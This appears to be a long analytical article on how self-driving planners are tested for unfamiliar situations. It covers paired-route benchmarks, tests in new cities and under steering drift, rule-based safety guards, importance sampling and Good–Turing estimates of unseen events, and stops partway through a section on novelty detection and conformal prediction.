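A planner may score lower on a new route simply because the route is harder. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one is altered in a single way, such as by replacing a pedestrian crossing the road with an animal. The altered routes cover 17 kinds of scenario that CARLA did not previously include. They average 219 metres, short enough for each to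 contain a single hazard.

The researchers ran seven learned driving models three times each. A run counted as a success if the car completed the route cleanly.

| Model | Input | Success, unaltered | Success, altered | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39% | 31% | −20% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36% | 28% | −24% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52% | 46% | −12% |
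| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 71% | 57% | −20% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79% | 55% | −31% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 79% | 61% | −22% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85% | 58% | −32% |

The average fall was 22.8%, and PlanT 2.0 had the largest. This model uses no sensors and receives the true position of every object, so errors of perception can't explain its failures. On routes with roadworks, its score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign in the lane. The model did nothing to avoid the sign, apparently because it had learned to change lanes in response to cones.

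TransFuser++ failed in a similar way on a blocked road. In one run it detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

The researchers compared the kinds of change using the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that rewards progress and deducts for infractions. For the four models that drove well on the unaltered routes, this combined score fell by 54% when they had to do something rare in their training, such as wait at a fully blocked road or stay behind people walking in the lane. SimLingo hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs. The score fell by 34% when the models had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, but by only 7% when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. Three of the four still stopped normally at signs partly covered by snow or stickers. Harmless distractions, such as roadworks in another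 lane, had the least effect.

The models did worst when a wall blocked the road. In four of the five versions, the wall had a full-size photograph of a road on it. All four models fell from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar could measure the distance to the wall.

A rule-based planner given exact object positions lost only 2% of its success rate on the altered routes, so the scenarios can be solved. But the researchers had extended that planner to handle the new scenarios, so its result isn't fair evidence that rules work better.

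### New cities and a car that pulls to one side

Canevaro and colleagues tested a larger change. They took five planners that had been trained or tuned on recordings from North America and Singapore and ran them, without further training, in 1,182 recorded scenes from four German cities and San Francisco. These scenes had far more pedestrians and cyclists. All five planners received object positions directly, so this too tested only planning.

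In a separate test, the researchers disturbed the car's steering and acceleration in the original cities. Some disturbances were random jitter, independent from moment to moment, and others were drifts that lasted around half a second at a time, like the push of a crosswind. The scores below are out of 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. The other road users follow their recorded paths.

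| Planner | Method | Original cities | New cities | Original cities, strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 48 | 70 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84 | 34 | 43 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with a rule-based layer | 93 | 37 | 63 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 37 | 53 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 73 | 87 |

The human drivers in the recordings scored 91 in the new cities, so it was possible to drive well there. PLUTO's score fell by 87%, from 93 to 12 in Sindelfingen, which is more than the 76% that the paper reports as the largest fall, for Diffusion Planner in Munich. The scores fell this far even though the researchers had relaxed several scoring limits for the new cities, after finding that the usual ones penalised safe human driving there.

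A lower score doesn't always mean more danger. PLUTO lost much of its score by hesitating or standing still, and it covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in only 53% of the new scenes. But it finished 89% of the scenes without causing a collision, the same share as CaRL, which scored twice as high overall. Diffusion Planner finished only 79% without causing one. The collision figures matter more than the overall score for judging safety, and they differed much less between the planners.

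The drift test supports the argument about compounding errors. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner lost about ten points more under strong drift than under equally strong jitter, because drift keeps pushing the car in the same direction and the planner has to bring it back. In one run, the car driven by Diffusion Planner slid away from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. The imitation planners had already trained on disturbed positions as a substitute for corrective training, but that was not enough here.

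CaRL had practised recovering from its own mistakes, and it lost at most 8% under either disturbance. That fits the theory, but CaRL is only one planner, and its training reward closely resembles the benchmark's scoring. The researchers say they can't yet separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the practice.

### Predicting other road users

A planner relies on forecasts of what others will do, so a poor forecast can make an otherwise good plan fail. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) introduced a standard test of forecasts under changed conditions in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*. They took about 45,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. For each of three kinds of scene, they kept that kind out of training and tested the predictors on it. They tested four established predictors (AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR) and a simple one that used only a vehicle's own past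 path.

| Scenes kept for the test | Error in final position | Forecasts that came too close to another road user |
|---|---|---|
| Most irrelevant road users, which the researchers then deleted | +21% | −22% |
| Highest safety-risk scores | +11% | +26% |
| Distinctive road layouts | +13% | −5% |

These figures are averages over all five predictors, and the position error is for the best of six forecasts. When the researchers split the scenes at random, the average position error rose by less than 1%.

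Deleting irrelevant road users raised position error the most, although it should not have changed the forecasts. Close approaches fell in that test, probably because there were fewer road users left to approach. The risky scenes matter most for safety. Position error rose least in those scenes, but more of the forecasts ran into another road user's path.

The road-layout test shows that predictors can do worse on unfamiliar roads even when those roads are simpler than the ones used for training. The roads kept for the test were mostly straight corridors, and the simple predictor's final error fell by 5% on them. But the errors of the four established predictors rose by between 8% and 37%. A planner trained in busy cities might therefore have trouble on a plain suburban road.

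Navarro and colleagues also warn against ranking models by how little their performance drops in new conditions. The simple predictor was the most stable overall, but its final error was typically 8 to 13 metres, compared with 2 to 3 metres for Wayformer. A useful report gives both the score in the new condition and how far it dropped from the score in the old one.

### From a simulator to a deployed car

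None of these figures can be used as a crash rate. Even the planners that caused the fewest collisions in the new cities caused them in about one in nine 15-second scenes, and no taxi service could operate at that rate. The scenes are unusually crowded, the other road users don't react, and nobody has weighted the situations by how often they occur on real roads.

The models are also research systems, and none is the software in Waymo's taxis, which combines learned components with a layer that checks each path. The experiments therefore don't show that a Waymo would drive into a wall with a road painted on it, but they give regulators and outside assessors reason to ask whether the company has run a similar test. Regulators and assessors could also ask Waymo to run paired tests in its own simulator and report how much each kind of change reduces success.

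Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that good results in CARLA don't guarantee good driving on real roads, but they consider such results a necessary first step. That claim is reasonable for models trained in CARLA, as most of those they tested were. It is a little too strong for a system trained on real camera images, which could fail in CARLA just because the graphics look artificial.

### More data and more general knowledge

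The most common proposal for making planners robust is to train them on more driving. More data should reduce ε, the chance of a mistake in a familiar situation, but it does little to teach planners to recover from mistakes if it shows only good driving. In the one-minute example, more data alone would have to make mistakes 30 times rarer to match corrective training. If errors fell with the square root of the amount of data, which is only an assumption, that would take 900 times as much data.

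Results from one family of models suggest that general improvement and robustness are partly separate. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that TransFuser v6, the successor to TransFuser++, succeeded on 93% of the unaltered Fail2Drive routes and 71% of the altered ones. The older model succeeded on 79% and 61%, so the new version is better in unfamiliar situations too. But it still lost 24% of its success rate when the routes changed, compared with 22% for the older model.

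Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, so a planner built on one might cope with floods or police officers even if its driving data contain none. Fail2Drive tested two such planners, with inconclusive results. Orion's performance had the smallest relative fall of the seven planners on the altered routes, but it succeeded on only about half of the unaltered ones. SimLingo drove much better on the unaltered routes, but its performance fell by 31% on the altered ones. When people were walking in its lane, its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, apparently because its training had taught it to describe following a vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images and text does not necessarily help.

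SimLingo did better in one of the roadworks tests. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, SimLingo's combined score fell from 76 to 56, while TransFuser++'s fell from 33 to zero. SimLingo's general knowledge may have helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Waymo has released a dataset of rare and difficult scenes for testing end-to-end systems. Real images avoid the problem of artificial graphics, but recordings alone allow only open-loop tests, in which the model's choices do not affect what happens next. A good score would therefore not show whether a model can recover from a difficult situation. Waymo's Gemini-trained component interprets hand signals, but in the May collision the car had obeyed the officer before it moved off, which suggests that interpreting signals is only part of the task.

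### Rules that check each command

Developers can also leave the learned planner unchanged and add rules that check each command before the car carries it out. Patiño Idarraga's team built such a check for TransFuser v6 and published their experiment in August 2026.

Their guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule turns the scene into a limit on the throttle, brake or steering. If there are d metres left before a hazard and the car can brake at a rate a, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

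v = √(2ad)

If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and has 20 metres left, the rule allows about 14 metres per second, or 32 mph. With 10 metres left, it allows 10 metres per second. The guard changes the planner's command only when that command exceeds the allowed speed, and then substitutes the nearest command within the limits. The guard also uses radar to detect solid objects without identifying them, which helps with obstacles that were missing from the training data.

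On the altered Fail2Drive routes, the guard raised the success rate from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. On the unaltered routes, the guard lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 92.3%. The drop was larger on Bench2Drive, another set of mostly familiar scenarios, where success fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

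The guarded car was also slower. It broke the simulator's minimum-speed rule on 92% of routes, up from 72%, and ran out of time more often. On a real road, some of that delay would block lanes and force cars behind to brake. The driving score, which penalizes both stalled routes and collisions, barely changed.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves but took the unguarded score from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so a difference in set-up could account for part of the gain of ten percentage points. Over 300 runs, that gain is probably too large to be chance, but the fall in vehicle collisions, from about 14 runs to 10, could easily be. The rules also suit this benchmark, because many of its altered routes place a solid object in the car's path.

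A guard can act only on what perception reports, and it can't find a route the planner hasn't proposed. In one run the planner steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car there.

None of the five rules would have kept the Waymo waiting for the hidden officer. The obstacle rule might have made it brake once the other vehicle came into view, perhaps too late. A suitable rule would be to obey an officer's last signal until the officer gives another, but if the officer then walked away, the car would block the junction. Engineers would have to decide how long the signal applies and what evidence would show that it no longer does. They can write the rule only after someone has thought of the situation, and in this case Waymo's recall followed a collision.

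## Finding and simulating rare events

Waymo's engineers could have simulated the collision with the hidden officer, but only if one of them had first imagined traffic passing between the car and the officer. Developers have to measure the danger from rare events they know about, such as a car cutting in or a child running into the road, and estimate the risk from events nobody has thought of yet. Simulation is good for measuring known dangers but helps much less with unknown ones, for which the best evidence is how often cars on real roads still meet something new.

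### Building a catalogue of dangerous situations

Developers collect known dangers in a scenario catalogue, a set of situations that a simulator or test track can reproduce. Entries can come from crash records, fleet logs or expert analysis, and each source has gaps.

Crash records show which situations hurt people. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 14 driving tasks that cover every type of multi-vehicle collision in local records, plus crashes with pedestrians. Together, these crash types made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. But such records mostly describe human errors, so tests based on them would leave out hazards that rarely fool people, such as a wall with a photograph of a road on it.

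Fleet logs also contain near misses and unusual events that were never reported to the police, but only from places where the fleet drives. Experts can add events before any car meets them, such as a burst water main, but they usually have little idea how often cars will meet them. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a project that sorted possible triggers of failure into five groups: the environment, the road infrastructure, interference with communications, other road users, and the car's own behaviour.

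Each entry stands for a family of cases, which testers create by varying a few numbers. For a cut-in, Liu and colleagues vary the gap and the difference in speed. If a car pulls in d metres ahead, travelling v metres per second slower, and holds its speed, the car behind must brake at v²/(2d) or more to avoid a collision, ignoring reaction time. With a gap of 10 metres and a difference of 5 metres per second, the minimum is 1.25 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. Doubling the speed difference raises it to 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking.

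The researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and graded possible cases by the braking they required. High-risk cases needed harder braking than about 99% of the human drivers had used. The researchers excluded trivial and impossible cases and chose 36 others, favoring more dangerous ones. They ran each case three times and counted even one collision as a failure.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 test tasks. It avoided every collision when other vehicles cut in, but it over-reacted in 81% of those cases, which raises the risk of rear-end collisions on a real road. It hit pedestrians who crossed outside a marked crossing in 79% of runs, and oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%.

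The researchers extend their results from 36 cut-ins to all possible cut-ins by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass the cases close to it. Another of their tests gives a reason to doubt this. In a simulated roundabout, Autoware froze when another car edged in, but only if the two cars were in a particular relative position. Evenly spaced test cases could easily miss that position.

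A catalogue also becomes less informative as developers use it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, explain this with the "pesticide paradox" from software testing. If engineers fix a system until it passes a set of tests, it is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Keeping some scenarios secret from the engineers until the final test would reduce the problem, but only for the kinds of scenario already in the catalogue.

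### Making a dangerous cut-in 1,000 times more common

A list of passes and failures doesn't give a crash rate, because the catalogue doesn't reproduce how often each situation occurs. Simulating ordinary traffic would eventually give one, but random testing can use almost all its runs on safe, uninformative cases, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out. Importance sampling avoids this by making dangerous events far more common in the simulator than on the road, then correcting for the difference. The arithmetic is the same as for reweighting road miles, but here the tester chooses the mix of situations.

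Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once every 100,000 miles and the car crashes in 2% of them. The car would then crash once every 5 million miles, so a tester simulating ordinary traffic would need 100 million miles to see about 20 crashes.

The tester instead makes cut-ins 1,000 times too frequent, or one every 100 miles. In 100,000 simulated miles there are now 1,000 cut-ins and about 20 crashes. Each crash counts as only a thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is

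20 × (1/1,000) ÷ 100,000 miles = 0.2 crashes per million miles

This is the true rate, and it took a thousandth of the driving.

Each simulated drive x gets the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is its probability on the road and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. A drive's weight is the product of the weights for its successive moments, so a drive with two cut-ins, each 1,000 times more likely in the simulator than on the road, counts as about a millionth of a drive.

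The correction requires the tester to know how often the event happens on real roads. If the tester assumes that dangerous cut-ins happen once every 100,000 miles, but they happen once every 20,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the error.

Simulating an event less often than it really happens causes a different problem. If the simulator produces opening car doors at a hundredth of their real frequency, one crash with a door counts as 100 crashes, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that crash happens to occur. If it never produces opening doors, the estimated crash rate leaves out the crashes they cause, and the result doesn't show that these are missing.

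### From a stretch of highway to a simulated town

An early demonstration, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018), applied importance sampling to a highway scenario and needed 2 to 20 times less simulation than plain random sampling. Extending the method to busy streets was harder because a tester could change the behaviour of so many road users.

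A University of Michigan team addressed this in 2023 by training the simulated drivers to challenge the car. Most driving is uneventful, so these drivers learn nothing about causing danger from most of the data. According to Mcity, the university's test centre, the team removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. The team called the method dense reinforcement learning and reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The speedup is greater for cars that crash less often, because more of their driving is uneventful and can be skipped.

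Some of the same researchers published a fuller scheme in October 2026, and their tests of Autoware come from it. The method paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes simulated traffic in which drivers behave much as real ones do, except that each has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of their six nearest neighbours. At each critical moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while the other vehicles drive normally.

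The simulator chooses that vehicle by multiplying the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a crash. It estimates this chance using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. Manoeuvres that people handle easily but the software doesn't may therefore be tested too rarely. The simulator also includes some ordinary behaviour to limit this problem.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million. That rate is far too high for a taxi service, but it makes Autoware an easy test of the method, because even ordinary simulation would have produced a crash about every 330 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would crash about every 330,000 miles, and the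 results don't show how well the method works at that level.

The laps also revealed faults that the researchers hadn't set out to test. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout freeze after hearing about it. Another time, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive through it. The testers hadn't known about this limitation, but the Autoware manual already listed it.

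Philip Koopman, a long-standing specialist in self-driving safety, argued in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". The roundabout freeze is a partial counterexample, since nobody had planned for it, but it happened in an ordinary encounter between two cars at a roundabout, which the researchers had put in the simulator. Simulation can reveal unknown failures in known kinds of event. These laps could not have included a flood or a police officer, because the simulator didn't contain either.

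The tests also bypassed perception by giving the software the exact position of every object. The operational design domain was limited to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, on streets with a 30 mph speed limit. The researchers repeated some of the laps with a real car on the track and virtual traffic around it. In one, the car had a green light and braked too late for a virtual vehicle that ran a red light. Using a real car made its movement more realistic but still left its perception untested.

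### Estimating how much nobody has seen

Statisticians have a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new without knowing what it will be. Good and Turing worked on the problem while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The Good–Turing estimate, as Hsu (2025) gives it in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, is

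chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁/n

where n is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

One way to see why this works is to remove each event from the record in turn and check whether its type appears among the rest. The type is missing exactly when it occurred only once, so N₁/n is the share of past events whose type would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

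Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events, which staff have sorted into 180 types, 60 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is about 60/1,000, or 6%. If the fleet has an unusual event every 10,000 miles, it meets a new type about every 167,000 miles. If it drives a million miles a week, it would meet about six new types a week.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, where n is the number of events. With 1,000 events, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is manageable.

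One example of a type is still too few to train or test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a study of machine-learning systems in general, extends the idea from unseen types to types with too little data. Suppose that 40 types in the invented log have occurred exactly twice. By the same reasoning, types seen exactly once account for about 2 × 40/1,000, or 8%, of future events. Adding the 6% for unseen types gives a chance of about 14% that the next event is of a type the fleet has met at most once.

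### What counts as a new type

The estimate depends heavily on how staff define a type of event. Tech Brew (2026) reported an example from Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A fleet has encountered this type thousands of times if staff define it as "pedestrian carrying something", but this may be the first case if they define it as "pedestrian carrying a disco ball".

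If the types were defined more finely, 700 of the same 1,000 events might each be the only one of their type, and the estimate would rise from 6% to 70%. With 20 broad types that had each occurred several times, it would fall to zero. The formula also gives a zero chance of a new type when applied to the seven main types of injury crash in Waymo's record, since none has occurred just once. This is only because the types are so broad that "with a pedestrian", for example, covers nearly everything that can happen to a pedestrian.

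A sensible definition treats events as different types if they call for different driving or affect the sensors differently. If a person has a disco ball, it makes little difference to the planner, which has to avoid the person anyway. It might need its own type for lidar, because its mirrors reflect the beam in odd directions.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a harder example. One person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and a worker holds a stop sign at roadworks. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign. In the first, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear, but in the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. An assessor should ask how a company defines its types of situation before looking at its estimate, because the company can lower the number by merging types.

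The formula also assumes that events are independent and that new events come from the same conditions as those already logged. A log from Phoenix is little use for learning about new events in Fairbanks. As with the mileage bound, a storm that floods 40 streets should count as one event, because counting each street separately would make a rare type of event look common.

Developers can also be misled if they check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, because it will sometimes be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an alternative that remains valid however often they check. Better estimators can also make the estimate modestly more accurate. Lee and Boehme's *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* reports a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's.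 The choice of types can change the estimate much more than the choice of estimator.

None of these methods measures harm. A 6% chance of encountering something new might cover only harmless things, such as more elaborate Halloween costumes, or it might include a bridge that is missing its deck.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Koopman argues that many surprises, each of them rare, can together make up most of the risk. In his 2018 talk, he imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer who tests it for a billion miles and fixes every fault that appears.

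In one version, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Each kind comes up about ten times in the test, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the other version, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The test again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are different kinds. The developer fixes about 1,000 kinds, or 1% of them, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians call a distribution with this much risk in very rare events heavy-tailed.

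The crash rate before the fixes is the same in both versions, so the developer needs the Good–Turing estimate to tell which one applies. With 100 kinds, almost none would have occurred exactly once by the end of the test, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 99%. A company that has sorted its surprises carefully therefore has a good idea of how much more testing and fixing would help. Outsiders would need a count of how many kinds have occurred once, twice and so on, which the company could publish without revealing any software.

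If much of the risk comes from a very large number of different rare hazards, developers may never catalogue enough of them by the usual method. Under ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without any equipment fault, developers find the conditions that trigger hazards, fix the problems and repeat. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards could be too expensive, even when all the evidence about known ones looks good.

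Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should spend more effort on basic competence, which is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show that unusual conditions are a minor risk. If such conditions made up 1% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, they would be about 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary driving.

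Koopman would also dispute what counts as ordinary, because his edge cases include new combinations of familiar things, which a crash report might describe as normal conditions. He also argues that, unless equipment has failed, any mistake by the car is by definition an edge case for which it had too little training. This definition is useful to engineers, who have to find gaps in the car's training whatever their cause. But it makes the argument impossible to test with crash reports, because every crash then supports it.

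The example with 100,000 kinds also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, but general skills can deal with many at once. A car that stops for any solid object in its path doesn't need separate training for sofas, ladders and fallen trees. The radar rule in Patiño Idarraga's guard worked this way. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly recommends using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and argues that cars need a way to detect when they have met a surprise.

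Public evidence doesn't show how heavy the tail of rare events is, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Waymo's recalls over floods, school buses and construction zones concerned events that happened more than once. These repeats don't establish that the number of kinds of surprise is manageable, because the most common kinds appear first whether or not the tail is heavy.

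### Elephants, tornadoes and floods on demand

A generative world model is a neural network that simulates a scene moment by moment, responding to what the car does. Engineers can use it to create events that their cars have never recorded, without building each object by hand.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The simulated scenes include an elephant, a tornado, a car-sized tumbleweed and the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow. Most driving simulators learn only from their developer's own road data, but this one can also use what Genie 3 learned from videos to simulate things Waymo's cars haven't met.

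Engineers can control the world model by describing the weather or time of day in words, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or making the car take a different path through a recorded drive. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings break down when the new path strays too far from the original, because the recordings may not show, for example, what was behind a parked van. The world model generates plausible detail to fill such gaps. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data, which would let Waymo test its software on snowy roads in Norway without sending a car there.

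This makes a catalogue much larger and more varied, because a developer can create hundreds of versions of one real flood by changing the water depth, light and traffic. It also weakens Koopman's objection a little, since the model can add details that nobody asked for, but an engineer usually still has to think of including a flood.

Engineers can't tell from a realistic simulated scene how often the event happens on real roads. They can generate 10,000 scenes with an elephant as easily as one, but they need the event's real frequency to weight the results in importance sampling. How often the model generates the event is no substitute, because its training videos reflect what people choose to film, and people are far more likely to film a tornado than a wet commute.

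The simulated sensors may also behave differently from real ones. The general videos contain no lidar, so the model has to infer what lidar would record in a flood from the lidar data Waymo gave it. That data includes few floods because the fleet avoids them. If the model generates a flat surface where real water would leave a gap in the lidar data, the software could pass the simulated test but fail on the road. Videos also don't record tyre grip or the force of moving water.

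Waymo's February 2026 announcement includes a simulation of a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. In April, a Waymo car drove into the flood in San Antonio. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had tested that version of its software on simulated floods, or whether any of them resembled a high-speed road with water across it. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the company gave no benchmark results or independent evaluation of the model.

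### Checking a simulator against the road

The simplest way to check a simulator is to replay a real event. Engineers rebuild the event, install the software version that was in the car and see whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment and stops in the same place. For the Santa Monica collision, the simulator should reproduce the speed at which the car hit the girl before engineers use it to estimate what would have happened at 12 mph instead of 17. One successful replay proves little, so engineers need many, including events they didn't use to build the simulator.

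Researchers can also compare predicted crash rates with observed ones, as Liu and colleagues did for human drivers in their simulated town. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types also closely matched records from Ann Arbor.

This agreement doesn't show that the simulator could predict crashes in a town whose records the researchers hadn't used, because they had tuned it towards crash records. In each round, they adjusted how often simulated drivers make each kind of error, by a factor of between 0.5 and 2, and ran the traffic again. They stopped when the mix of crashes fitted, so a close match shows that the tuning worked. The researchers also reported traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real data to compare them with.

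A stronger test would be to publish a prediction before a driverless service opens and compare it with the result. Suppose a simulator predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in a new city, the same as Waymo's overall rate. That means 6.7 crashes over the first 10 million miles, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 2 to 12. If the true rate were twice the prediction, the count would still be 12 or lower about 40% of the time, so the test would often miss an error that large. Testing a prediction about serious crashes would take far longer.

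Testing whether simulated sensor data is realistic requires real and simulated data from the same scene. Engineers can run the same perception software on both and compare its mistakes one by one, because overall error rates can match by coincidence. Suppose the software misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians in real rain and 40 of the same 1,000 in simulated rain, but misses only 10 of them in both. The miss rate is 4% each time, but the simulation failed to reproduce 30 of the 40 real misses.

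Waymo could run this comparison for ordinary rain, since its cars record camera and lidar data together, but it has no real tornado data to compare. Floods are in between, because a company can flood a test track, drive up to the water slowly and check whether the real lidar data have the same gaps as the simulated data.

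## Checking what the car does when it is unsure

However many events developers simulate, their cars will still meet some that nobody thought of. A sensible driver who has never seen a burst water main can slow down, stop and ask someone what to do. Similarly, a driverless car may not have to master every situation if it can recognise an unfamiliar one and respond safely.

A self-driving car has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar and choose a response that is safe in that situation. If it can't continue alone, it also needs timely and correct help. Suppose detection, response and help each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent. All three then succeed about 86% of the time (0.95³), so at least one fails in about one in seven unfamiliar situations where the car needs help.

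### Why most novelty alarms are false

In novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, software scores each scene by how little it resembles the training data. Engineers choose a threshold, and the car raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. An alarm in a familiar scene is a false alarm, and an unfamiliar scene that scores below the threshold is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

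Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a hypothetical detector tries to flag those scenes. With a low threshold, it catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar scenes. With a high threshold, it catches 60% and raises a false alarm in 0.05% of familiar scenes.

| In a million scenes | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes caught | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
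| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 11% |

Most alarms are false at either threshold because familiar scenes are much more common than unfamiliar ones. If each scene lasts ten seconds, a taxi that drives for 15 hours a day would have 54 false alarms a day at the low threshold and meet something unfamiliar about every two days. It can't stop for every alarm without blocking roads. If it asked a person each time, that person would soon get used to telling it to carry on.

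In a test where half the scenes were unfamiliar, 99% of the same detector's alarms at the low threshold would be real. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports what share of the test scenes were unfamiliar.

An alert is also useful only if engineers have decided how the car should respond. Hodge and colleagues say developers should specify the immediate action for each alert before deploying the system. A mild alert might make the car slow down and leave more room, while a stronger one might make it stop.

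### Three ways to score a scene

A network's confidence score is the easiest to use, but it can be very high for images unlike anything in the network's training data. Engineers have developed several alternatives.

One way to estimate how unsure a car is is to measure disagreement between models. Engineers train, say, five networks on the same data from different random starting points and use the spread in their answers as the uncertainty score. All five might give an ordinary pedestrian a probability above 95% of being a pedestrian, but give someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume anything from 10% to 90%. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Because they all learn from the same data, they can also give the same wrong answer when that data lacks relevant examples.

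Measuring feature distance requires only one network. Before the network labels an image, it reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, and the software measures how far these are from the features of the training images. But the network keeps only the details that helped it label images during training. If it learned to recognise roadworks by their cones, a warning sign without cones may produce much the same features as an empty lane.

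Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the copy produced when a separate network compresses and rebuilds it. The network is trained only on familiar scenes, so it should rebuild an overturned lorry badly, which gives a high score. The method can fail because the score also depends on how simple the image is. Smooth grey floodwater may be as easy to rebuild as a wet road, and a familiar street full of moving leaves may be hard to rebuild.

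None of these scores reliably detects a confident wrong answer about a scene that looks normal. For example, five camera networks would probably all classify the road as clear if they were shown the wall from the Fail2Drive tests that has a photograph of a road on it. A conflicting lidar reading could reveal the error, if the software acts on it.

### Putting a margin around a forecast

Conformal prediction gives each forecast a margin of error and a stated chance that the margin is wide enough. Engineers run the predictor on cases it did not train on, measure how far each forecast was from what happened, and sort the errors by size.

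With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, the safety margin is the 90th smallest error. If that is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.2 metres from each pedestrian's predicted position. If the new forecast is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the past errors, so it has a 90% chance of being within the margin. For K past errors and an accepted failure chance δ, the rank to use, counting from the smallest error, is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

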